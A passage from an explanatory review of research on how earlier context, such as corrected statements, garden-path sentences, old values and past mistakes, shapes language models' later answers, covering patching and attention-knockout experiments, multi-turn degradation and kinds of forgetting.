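Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, saves hidden states from one run and writes them over the matching states in the other. If the output changes, those states affected it. In the meeting example, one could save the state of "Friday" from "The meeting is on Friday" and write it over the state of "Thursday". A shift in the answer towards Friday would mean that later tokens use the information stored at that position. Ok and Lee used this method to give answer options the states those options would have had after the passage. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists causal tracing, causal mediation analysis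 and interchange intervention as other names for the method.

Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to others by extending the mask $M$ to those pairs, without editing the states directly. Blocking only the answer tokens from attending to a passage prevents them from reading it directly, but they can still get information about it from the cached states of tokens in between. Blocking every later token from attending to the passage removes this indirect route too. Comparing the two results distinguishes the passage's direct influence from its relayed influence.

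Suppose that in the four-token table from the first section, "Monday" had picked up some information about Thursday in an earlier layer, so that its value is (0.2, 1) instead of (0, 1). The Thursday part of the output is then 0.24 from "Thursday" itself plus 0.64 × 0.2 from "Monday", or 0.37. Blocking the answer's attention to "Thursday" raises the weight of "Monday" to 0.84 and leaves a Thursday part of 0.84 × 0.2, or 0.17. The rest would disappear only if "Monday" had also been unable to attend to "Thursday".

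The effect of hiding a passage from later tokens also depends on which layers the block covers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a trigger phrase that makes a model change language. Hiding the phrase only in the late layers had no effect, because other tokens had already taken in the information by then. The signal weakened as the block was extended back to layer 17.

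A knockout can also miss a route when another one carries the same information. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked models a question, withdrew part of the evidence and asked again. On bAbI, a set of short stories about where people and things are, the models were right in 69.4% of the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Blocking the last prompt token's attention to the evidence lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, and blocking its attention to the model's earlier answer lowered it by 9.0. Blocking both lowered it by 39.3. Each source could largely substitute for the other, though Park and colleagues caution that the runs had separate histories, which limits causal conclusions. Their other three datasets did not show this pattern.

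### An abandoned reading persists

The most detailed evidence on these routes comes from garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first read "the deer" as the object of "hunted". When they reach "ran", they have to reinterpret it as the subject of a new clause. People who have just read a garden-path sentence are slightly more likely to give the next verb an object, as if the abandoned reading were still active.

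A study Ding published in October 2026 looked for the same effect in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. After a garden-path sentence, each model read the start of an unrelated sentence and had to choose between "While the nurse washed the baby," and "While the nurse washed, the baby". The two differ only in where the comma falls. If the abandoned reading persists, it should make the model favour the first, where the baby is the object of "washed".

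A plain before-and-after comparison would not do, because a garden-path sentence also lacks a comma and contains a particular kind of verb. Ding therefore compared several opening sentences:

| Opening sentence | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | (the garden path) |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | same verb, but the comma prevents the misreading |
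| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | no comma, but a verb that can't take an object |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | neither |
| While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | the deer really is the object |

With $L$ as the log-odds of the object reading in the nurse sentence, the residue of the abandoned reading is

$$A=(L_{\text{hunted}}-L_{\text{slept}})-(L_{\text{hunted,}}-L_{\text{slept,}})$$

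where a comma in the subscript marks the version with a comma. Each bracket compares two sentences with the same punctuation, and the brackets use the same pair of verbs. What remains is the part of the effect that needs both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which are the conditions for the misreading.

The residue was positive in all 22 models that took this test, and clearly above zero in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats. Adding one nat to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7, so 0.72 nats roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. This average is 76% of the effect of the last sentence in the table, where the deer really is an object. The residue was also positive in every model on two further sets of sentences, with medians of 0.36 and 1.05 nats.

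Other explanations account for at most part of the effect. The model might learn that this writer omits commas, but about two thirds of the original difference (0.47 nats) remained when the comparison sentence replaced "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object. The string "hunted the deer" might also prime "washed the baby" regardless of grammar. The median residue fell to 12% of its former size with "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the string is the same but the deer can't be the object. The drop was smaller in some of the stronger models. In Llama-3.1-70B the residue was still 45% of its former size, so the string alone explains a good deal of the effect there.

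The residue also affected what the models wrote. When 12 models freely continued "While the nurse washed", the residue raised the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5 percentage points.

### Where the residue is stored

The garden-path sentence and the sentence where the deer is the object share every word through "the deer", so the causal mask makes the states of "the deer" identical in both. The states of "ran into the woods" come later and can represent the corrected reading. Later text could draw on either set of states, and the architecture alone doesn't determine which it uses.

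In a patching experiment on nine models, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the garden-path sentence, at every layer, with the states of the same words from the version with the comma, where the deer is already a subject. The model then recomputed the rest of the sentence. The tokens of the nurse sentence attended to new keys and values in one part of the garden-path sentence and to the original ones elsewhere.

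Replacing the states at "the deer" left an average of 37% of the residue. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it left 1%, though the uncertainty allows for about 20%. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" instead left the residue at about its full size. Because patching can itself do damage, Ding also inserted states of "the deer" from a different context in which it was still misread as an object. Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, which means that the reading stored in the states mattered, not the act of replacing them.

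This is a clear case of direct reading. It also happens fairly early in the network, since replacing the noun's states only in the upper half of the layers had no effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B.

The corrected reading also leaves a trace. After a garden-path sentence, models adapt to the correct structure, and they adapt more strongly the less predictable "ran" was. This adaptation reaches later text mainly through the states of "ran into the woods". It has the opposite effect to the trace of the misreading, and both remain in the context.

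### Corrected statements take another route

The same study tested plain corrections, such as the meeting that moves from Thursday to Monday. It used 200 items built from ten templates, including a meeting day, a city of residence and a favourite colour. A prompt like "To confirm, the meeting is on" followed each correction, and Ding measured the odds of the old value against the new one. In the control, the first sentence became "The dinner is on Thursday", so the word "Thursday" still appeared in the text, but not as the day of the meeting.

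Relative to this control, the overridden value shifted predictions towards itself by 0.6 to 2.3 nats in eight of nine models, which multiplies its odds by between 1.8 and 10. If the control gave "Thursday" odds of 1 to 99 against "Monday", a shift of 0.6 nats would raise its share from 1% to about 1.8%, and a shift of 2.3 nats would raise it to about 9%, so the model would still usually answer "Monday". The full contamination could well be larger, since the comparison with the control excludes any effect of simply seeing the word. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predictions shifted away from the overridden value by 2.2 nats.

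Knockout gave a different result from the garden path. Ding found that in six of the nine models, the overridden statement's pull on the answer survived when the answer could not attend to the statement, but vanished when no later token could. In those models, the value reached the answer through the tokens in between, including those of the correction. In the other three (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B), blocking only the answer's attention to the statement halved the pull or removed it, which suggests that the value reached the answer directly.

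| Model | Share of the pull left when the answer can't attend to the old statement | Share left when no later token can |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.08 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −3.02 | 2.90 |

The results for the first five models fit well with relay through cached states. In all five, the pull toward the old value even grew when the answer could no longer attend to the old statement. Perhaps attending to that statement directly helps a model identify it as the one the correction replaced. The sixth relaying model is presumably Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the cached states would relay a push away from the old value.

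The evidence for direct reading is weaker. The Llama-3.1-70B results are as expected, but in the two Qwen2.5 models the pull returned to full size or more when no later token could attend to the statement. This also blocks the answer from attending to the statement, so the pull should have dropped here too. Qwen2.5-32B also started with the smallest pull, 0.56 nats, which makes its ratios unstable.

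One of Ding's predictions about the mechanism failed. When "Mistake:" comes before the first sentence, the model computes that sentence's states with the warning already in context. Ding expected that patching these states into the ordinary context would reduce the pull, as patching "the deer" had done. In the eight models with a positive pull, between 72% and 108% of the pull remained. The explanation that garden paths and corrections exert their influence through different routes came after this result, so it needs a test on new material. The items also follow templates, and corrections in real conversations are seldom so regular.

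Relay makes "Thursday" harder to undo. Removing the sentence's own entries from the KV cache can leave its effect in place, because the entries for "Correction" and "Monday" still reflect the sentence.

### Old and new values in longer conversations

Longer dialogues give a similar result. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the dialogues, users look for hotels, restaurants and the like, and the model must write a database query with the right values, such as the area or price range.

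Dokme and Heck blocked all later tokens from attending to the words in which the user had stated a value. The models then chose the right value 20–24% of the time, down from 47–61%. Blocking other stretches of the same length changed accuracy by less than one point. The researchers also swapped the states of a stated value for those of another value, taken from an otherwise identical dialogue, and the models wrote the swapped-in value in 58–67% of cases, up from 9–12%. So later answers depend on what is stored at the original mention. But the block cut off both direct reading and relay through later tokens' cached states, so its effect can't be attributed to either route alone. Dokme and Heck also note that the block is not complete erasure.

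Another of their measurements supports direct reading. A linear classifier could identify a value from the states at its mention with 96–99% accuracy. Three turns later, just before the model wrote its query, accuracy was only 18–31%. It rose to 62–94% once the field name, such as "area:", was in place. The models seem to fetch a value when they need it rather than carry it in every later state, although a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

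To see what an update does, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues with the same two values in the same places. Only a closing cue determined whether the first value was still current or the second had replaced it. Hiding the first value lowered its log-odds by an average of 14.7 nats when it was current and 6.3 nats when it was not, so the update reduced the old mention's influence but did not eliminate it. A change of 6.3 nats is a factor of about 550 in the odds, far more than the pull Ding measured, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Hiding the only mention of a value also removes the word itself from view, whereas Ding's control kept the word in the context.

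After a user changed a value, the new mention's advantage over the old one shrank as the dialogue went on. In the turn where the user made the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. Those four may still have used the new value, because anything said about either value in the meantime stayed visible.

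Some real mistakes occurred because an old value was still visible to the model. The researchers collected cases in which an unmodified model had put a superseded value in its query, then hid the old mention. This fixed 17 of 28 errors by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 47 of 121 by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while hiding something irrelevant fixed only 7–11%. It rarely made a correct query wrong (2 of 692 and 9 of 702, respectively). However, someone had to know which mention was out of date. The remaining errors show that a visible old value is only one reason a model gives a stale answer.

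### Which parts of the network carry it?

Patching can also trace a signal between parts of the network instead of between words. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used it this way to study anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to draw an estimate towards it. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions with nine possible answers. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of X's. The answers of all four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, shifted towards the number in the sentence.

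The team then scored each connection between attention heads and feed-forward networks by how much it contributed to the shift. Sets of connections reproduced the effect better than sets of single components. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high numbers, and a set chosen for one worked almost as well for the other. A model therefore seems to use much the same pathway for both. Further training can change which connections matter, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own top 5% for low numbers recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% identified in its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. The multiple-choice format may also miss other pathways that a model would use when it writes an estimate freely.

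Attention keys may be the deciding factor when a model answers with an outdated value. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test head by head, on prompts where it made this error. Patching selected inputs to a single head's key closed 75% of the score gap between a failed and a successful run, compared with 6% for random inputs.

Another repair gave the update itself the attention key it had in a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value.

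## When earlier text distorts later answers

A model computes new tokens from earlier ones both when it follows an instruction from fifty messages back and when it repeats a mistake from just as far back. The counterfactual test measures how much a passage influenced an answer, but not whether that influence was wanted. To call the influence contamination, we also need a standard for how the passage should have affected the answer.

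### Wanted and unwanted influence

In the meeting example, whether the mention of Thursday should affect the answer depends on the question. "When is the meeting?" should get the same answer as if nobody had mentioned Thursday. "Which day did I give first?" should get "Thursday", and the first sentence is the only evidence for that answer. A general rule such as "remove outdated text" therefore can't be right for both questions.

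The standard is less obvious when the earlier text has some bearing on the answer, and anchoring is a good test of this. The number in the slot-machine experiment was irrelevant to the question, so any effect it had on the estimates was contamination. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave anchors to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked it to estimate some quantities that were general knowledge and others that concerned commodities Bose had invented. On the index used, 0 means the anchor made no difference and 1 means the model essentially returned the anchor as its answer. People score about 0.49.

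The median index was 0.000 on general knowledge in all six versions of the prompt, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities. The anchor was the only information the model had about the invented quantities, and Bose notes that relying on it was arguably rational, so the large effect doesn't necessarily indicate severe contamination. The counterfactual test can't separate bias from sensible use of evidence here, because removing the anchor would change the answer in either case.

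The experiment covers one model and includes no items on which the model has partial knowledge. Those would be the hardest to judge, because a number of doubtful relevance should then influence the answer somewhat without determining it. The anchor had no effect on the model's answers about known facts, but it may still have changed the probabilities behind those answers.

A little arithmetic shows why the same earlier text can help or harm. Suppose a prompt contains $n_1$ noisy measurements of one quantity, then $n_2$ measurements of another, and a model estimates the second quantity by averaging everything. Let the two quantities differ by $\Delta$ and let each measurement have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is

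$$\left(\frac{n_1\Delta}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

compared with $\sigma^2/n_2$ if the model uses only the relevant measurements. The old ones pull the average the wrong way but also reduce its noise. They help on balance when $\Delta^2<\sigma^2(1/n_1+1/n_2)$. With ten measurements of each and $\sigma=1$, that means a difference below about 0.45.

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* analyzes prompts that contain examples of several tasks in sequence. It studies linear attention, a simplified form without softmax, and splits the prediction error into bias, variance and interference between tasks. It gives conditions under which earlier tasks improve the predictions and others under which they provably make them worse. Softmax attention can concentrate on the relevant examples much better than linear attention can, so the theory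 explains why interference occurs better than it predicts how large the interference is in a chat model.

### Old values against new ones

The meeting has one outdated day. A patient's blood pressure or the status of an order may have hundreds of outdated values, and then the older ones can disturb recall of the newest. Psychologists call this proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested it with a stream of updates to several categories. One of their small examples has three categories with four values each:

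| Category | Superseded values, in order | Newest value |
|---|---|---|
| visual art | Braque, Pollock, Basquiat | seascape |
| tools | hook remover, plunger, ruler | hammer |
| landform | moraine, plain, valley | dune |

The model reads the twelve pairs in mixed order, so "visual art: Pollock" comes just before "landform: moraine". It must then give the current value of each category. The right answers are "seascape", "hammer" and "dune", all among the last four pairs. If the model answers "Basquiat" for visual art, it has given an old value.

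The full test had 46 categories with between 3 and 400 values each, for up to 18,400 pairs. Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. At 400 values, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero, while the largest models kept fairly high accuracy. When there were few updates, models that answered wrongly tended to give a value just before the newest one, but as the updates increased they gave much older values, and eventually some that had never appeared.

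To check whether the length of the stream explained the errors, Wang and Sun also kept the length fixed and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly every answer right when it had to track two of the 46 categories, but less than 5% right when it had to track all of them. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, although reporting 46 values is also a larger task than reporting two.

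Softmax may be one reason why the number of old values matters. Suppose the newest value scores 3 above each old one in some attention head. With three old values, it gets $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 87%, of the weight they share, but it gets only 17% with 99 old values and 5% with 399. To keep half the weight against $k$ old values, it needs a lead of $\ln k$. This logarithmic dependence resembles the measured decline, but Wang and Sun tested answers, not attention heads, so softmax is only a plausible explanation.

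Changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. An instruction near the end of the stream to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 values per category, and the errors now clustered around the values just before the instruction. Telling the model to pay close attention to the updates that followed, or announcing a new session, did little. When asked where the answer would be, models correctly said it would be at the end but were no more accurate. Written reasoning didn't help much either. In three of four pairs, the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary one.

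Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange: a question about the current values, an invented reply from the model, and a new user message that introduced the remaining updates as a fresh task. With the exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per category as it otherwise did at 30 to 45, though accuracy still declined as the stream grew. The exchange makes the model discount everything before it, so it doesn't help if a later question concerns an early value.

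### Do new values disturb old ones as much?

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used a similar task. They gave 39 models the same streams and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and 3% of the latest. In every model, old values harmed recall of new ones more than new values harmed recall of old ones, whereas experiments on people usually find the opposite.

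When a model got the latest value wrong, it gave an older value from the same category 56% of the time and no value 42.5% of the time. It almost never invented one. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain an advantage because every later token can attend to them, but they did not examine the models' internals to test this.

They also conclude that reasoning models are good at keeping old values and poor at finding new ones. Their main example, OpenAI's o1, should be treated with caution. They score each model by the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale, with a maximum of about 188. On this measure, o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones. A model would score 22.0 if it answered everything correctly with three values per category and nothing correctly with ten or more. Since o1 could still recall the first of 300 values perfectly, such a sudden drop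 may reflect a failure to return usable answers rather than interference.

Claude 4.5 Opus handled both questions well, scoring 178.4 and 170.3. This is good evidence that a transformer can do the task, at least with up to 300 values per category. It is less clear why some models do better than others. Wang and Sun found that old values interfered less with larger models, while Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable link with size, using estimated sizes for the commercial models. For a single correction, such as changing Thursday to Monday, the practical risk is much lower than the results for long streams suggest.

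### When a model answers too early

In the update task, all the outdated text comes from the user, but in an ordinary conversation much of it comes from the model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated users explaining a task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions for coding, maths, writing and similar tasks into pieces, and had another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

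In one of the maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours". The right answer is five, because melting reduces the net gain to 12 an hour. To reach it, the model has to abandon its earlier calculation, which was reasonable before the user mentioned the melting.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the performance with the full instruction, so splitting it had lost little information. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The reasoning models OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about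 as badly as the rest.

A further test comes close to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. After the bit-by-bit conversation, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o then averaged 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the recap. When the list of pieces was the only message, it averaged 90.9%. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation lowered GPT-4o's average by about 14 points. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's average by about 18 points.

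Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. This fits the start of the problem well, since a model that answers an incomplete request has to guess the rest. It may not explain the gap after a full recap, when nothing is left to guess. Laban and Hayashi found that models relied too heavily on their earlier wrong attempts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* supports this finding, because removing the model's replies from similar maths conversations recovered part of the lost accuracy.

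Training can remove most of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used one model as both teacher and student. They trained the student, which saw a task spread over a conversation, to answer more like the teacher, which saw the whole task in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. These models could still attend to all the earlier text, so access to it isn't enough on its own to make a model get lost. Chen and colleagues also say that even frontier models show the gap without such training.

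### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An early answer can make later answers worse even when the next question is new. Sinha, Arun and colleagues demonstrated this with simple sums in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total.

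The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. If the history gave 40 where the true total was 45, and the next word was worth 7, then 47 counted as right. This measure therefore penalized only new errors, not those carried over from earlier totals.

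Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of mistakes in the history rose. Many models were less accurate than at the start even when the history had no mistakes, which is an effect of length. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They explain that models learn in training to produce a likely continuation, and a transcript full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its answers did not fully eliminate it.

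Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may lead the model to treat each turn more independently. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers.

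### Do reasoning models still repeat errors?

An earlier error distorts a reasoning model's later answers when it concerns the problem the model is trying to solve. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models with failed attempts in the context. Performance fell most in smaller open-weight models, but frontier models also did worse. When GPT-OSS-20B had to improve its own previous answer repeatedly, its answers got worse.

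The experimenters measured how similar attempts were in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the distance between two solutions is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. New solutions were closer to the failed attempt when the model had seen it. Labelling the attempt as incorrect did not remove the effect, and models went on to make errors with a similar structure.

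This is compatible with the Qwen3 result. In the running sum, a reasoning model can look up one number and add it without considering how the earlier turns went. But a failed attempt at the same puzzle contains steps that look useful, so the model may draw on it. Some of those steps may be right, so it is hard to say how much a new attempt should differ from the old one.

Models also have trouble recovering from errors in their own reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted irrelevant or otherwise unhelpful passages into models' reasoning. Large models could identify irrelevant passages almost perfectly when asked, but often failed to recover when the same passages were inserted into their reasoning. With short irrelevant passages, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest.

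*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, after the user or the model had already given wrong answers. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated a mistake from the context more than 75% of the time. With four options and one wrong answer in the context, random errors would repeat it a third of the time. That baseline is rough because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the models also repeated mistakes they had been unlikely to make unprompted. They became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, even an incorrect one, so their confidence is little help in spotting these errors.

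### How common is it in real conversations?

Most of these experiments put errors into the context on purpose, but *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* gives a rough idea of how often the problem arises in practice. GPT-5.2 wrote replies to 150 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for errors, false claims or habits of style carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), and at least one turn in 39.3% of the conversations. Only some of the flags were checked by hand.

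Most often, the model kept following an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else. In one conversation, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, asked for a rival method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct t-SNE code when the UMAP code was left out of the context.

For the 96 flagged cases in the three main categories, the researchers also replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text or code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Every flag disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. But this result is partly built into the test, since a mistake can't carry over from a reply that has been removed.

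A model's replies can also be useful. The researchers compared the full history with several shorter versions, using four models and GPT-5 as the judge:

| What the model saw besides the new message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | often better |
| Only the latest exchange | often about as good |
| User's messages without the replies | modestly lower quality |
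| Nothing | much worse |

The shorter versions did so well partly because 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered without any history. Others gave enough detail for the model to write a new answer from the user's messages alone. The model's earlier replies mattered when the user referred to them. For example, one user asked for references and then complained, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier list, the model can't identify which reference to replace.

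Choosing which replies to keep is therefore better than dropping them all. The researchers trained a small classifier to make this choice for each message. This method kept more than 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. The modest saving suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which replies will matter.

### Verdicts on unrelated items

Earlier answers can affect a model's judgment of a different item. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item came alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 other questions with answers. These answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common verdict after the earlier answers differed from its verdict on the item alone.

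Five earlier turns shifted the verdicts about as much as fifty. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception, since a closer look at its probabilities showed that they kept moving between 5 and 50 turns. Temkit did not test fewer than five turns, so the full effect may appear even sooner. The position of the five biased turns within a 50-turn conversation made no difference. Items on which a model was already undecided shifted by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for items on which it always gave the same verdict.

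The direction of the shift is uncertain. Temkit reports an average move of about five points towards "no". But the score for mostly-"no" histories was negative, which under the study's formula means that "no" became less likely after them. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 Nano on code review, mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories both made "yes" more likely, and evenly split histories still shifted verdicts by about ten points. The evidence that history affects verdicts is therefore stronger than the evidence that models follow the majority answer. About 7% of the replies were also too unclear to count, and the overall effect nearly vanishes under the least favourable assumption about them.

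This seems to be contamination, because whether a program has a security hole doesn't depend on the programs reviewed before it, and Temkit made most of the histories lopsided on purpose. Earlier verdicts can still be legitimate guidance on how strict to be. A teacher who has marked ten essays, for example, may judge the eleventh more consistently because of them.

### Changes of manner in long sessions

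The longest contexts in these studies come from coding agents, which read files, run programs and edit code for hours. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such work changes a model's manner as an assistant. They collected 57 real sessions and copied the context at various points. They added an unrelated question to each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy afterward so that the question could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and structure.

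A model that might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat might choose Python and explain why after hours of coding. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models using one session with 9,643 agent steps, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. Seventeen models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed.

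Across all the sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, which replaces older context with a summary, did not reset it. Over 169 compactions, the shift changed by close to zero on average. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so real coding work in general seems to cause the shift, rather than particular events in one project.

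The size of the effect depends on which model judges the answers. When five models rated answers from the wider collection, their ratings differed even on whether the average change was a drop or a rise. The ratings agreed more on which models changed most. It is also debatable whether naming a favourite language is a fault, since some developers may prefer that to a disclaimer.

Distortion is easier to judge when the prompt requires a strict output format. Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The four Claude models in the main comparison broke this rule more often after the coding session than after filler, and several models from other companies wrote much longer replies. But when the task continued, real session history also helped models fill in the details of the next tool call, because it contained the file names and error messages they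 needed. Deleting the session would have removed these details along with its unwanted effect on style.

A short reminder of how an assistant should behave, with an example of the required format, brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. Other short reminders worked about as well on some of the tests, so the interruption may matter more than its wording. Newer models still differ widely. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

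## Forgetting, failing to find and ignoring

When a context gives a day as Thursday and later corrects it to Monday, both days remain available to the model. Users may still complain that it has forgotten the correction if it answers "Thursday", or say that it has rightly forgotten Thursday if it answers "Monday". People use "forgetting" for at least five conditions, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

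| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The text has left the context window | Change the day in the old message and keep everything else. The next-token probabilities stay the same. |
| The text is in the window, but the model fails to use it | Point to the text without repeating it. The right answer returns. |
| The text is in the window, and the model keeps it out of the answer | Withdraw the instruction to ignore it, or ask "Which day did I give first?" The model gives the text. |
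| The model has read the text, but its architecture lets the trace decay | Add more and more neutral text after it. Recall keeps getting worse, and reminders don't restore it. |
| Training has changed the weights | Ask in a new conversation, using the model from before the training and the one from after it. Only the earlier model answers correctly. |

If a reminder works, the text was still available, but a failed reminder is only weak evidence that the text was unavailable, since a better one might have worked.

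### Text, traces and knowledge that are gone

Text leaves the window when a conversation outgrows it, or when a program sends the model only the latest messages. The model then no longer uses that text directly to compute the next token, but the text can still have an effect through later messages that drew on it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a user who starts a chat with "I live in Paris". The fourth message draws on the first, and the eighth draws on the fourth. The eighth message therefore contains information about where the user lives, even though the first had left the window by then. The test in the table doesn't detect this relay through written text, because changing the first message now leaves the fourth as it was. The test can confirm that text is gone without ruling out that it still has influence.

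Standard attention doesn't weaken its cached keys and values with each new token, so decay requires a different design, such as a recurrent layer that multiplies its stored state by a number below one at every token. At 0.99 per token, a trace shrinks to 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000.

Changes to the weights can take the form of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities from earlier training, or unlearning, in which developers deliberately try to remove particular knowledge. Harmon et al. (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards. On multiple-choice questions, this count needs a correction for lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options both times will be right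 first and wrong later in 1/4 × 3/4 of cases, or about 19%, without having forgotten anything.

Unlearned knowledge can also remain in the model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that knowledge that seemed to be gone when testers asked a single question could resurface over several turns. With Zephyr, an open chat model, putting a dialogue with a similar structure before the question was enough to bring it back. In other cases, a dialogue on a related subject strengthened the forgetting. Knowledge that comes back without further training was still in the weights, so the unlearning had at least partly suppressed it rather than removed it.

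### An unused instruction is not a lost one

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right moment later, such as posting a letter on the way home. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for something similar in OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt contained a formatting instruction that a program could check, such as writing only in capitals or ending with a set phrase. Most prompts also asked the model to answer a trivia or exam question, solve maths problems or summarise a news article.

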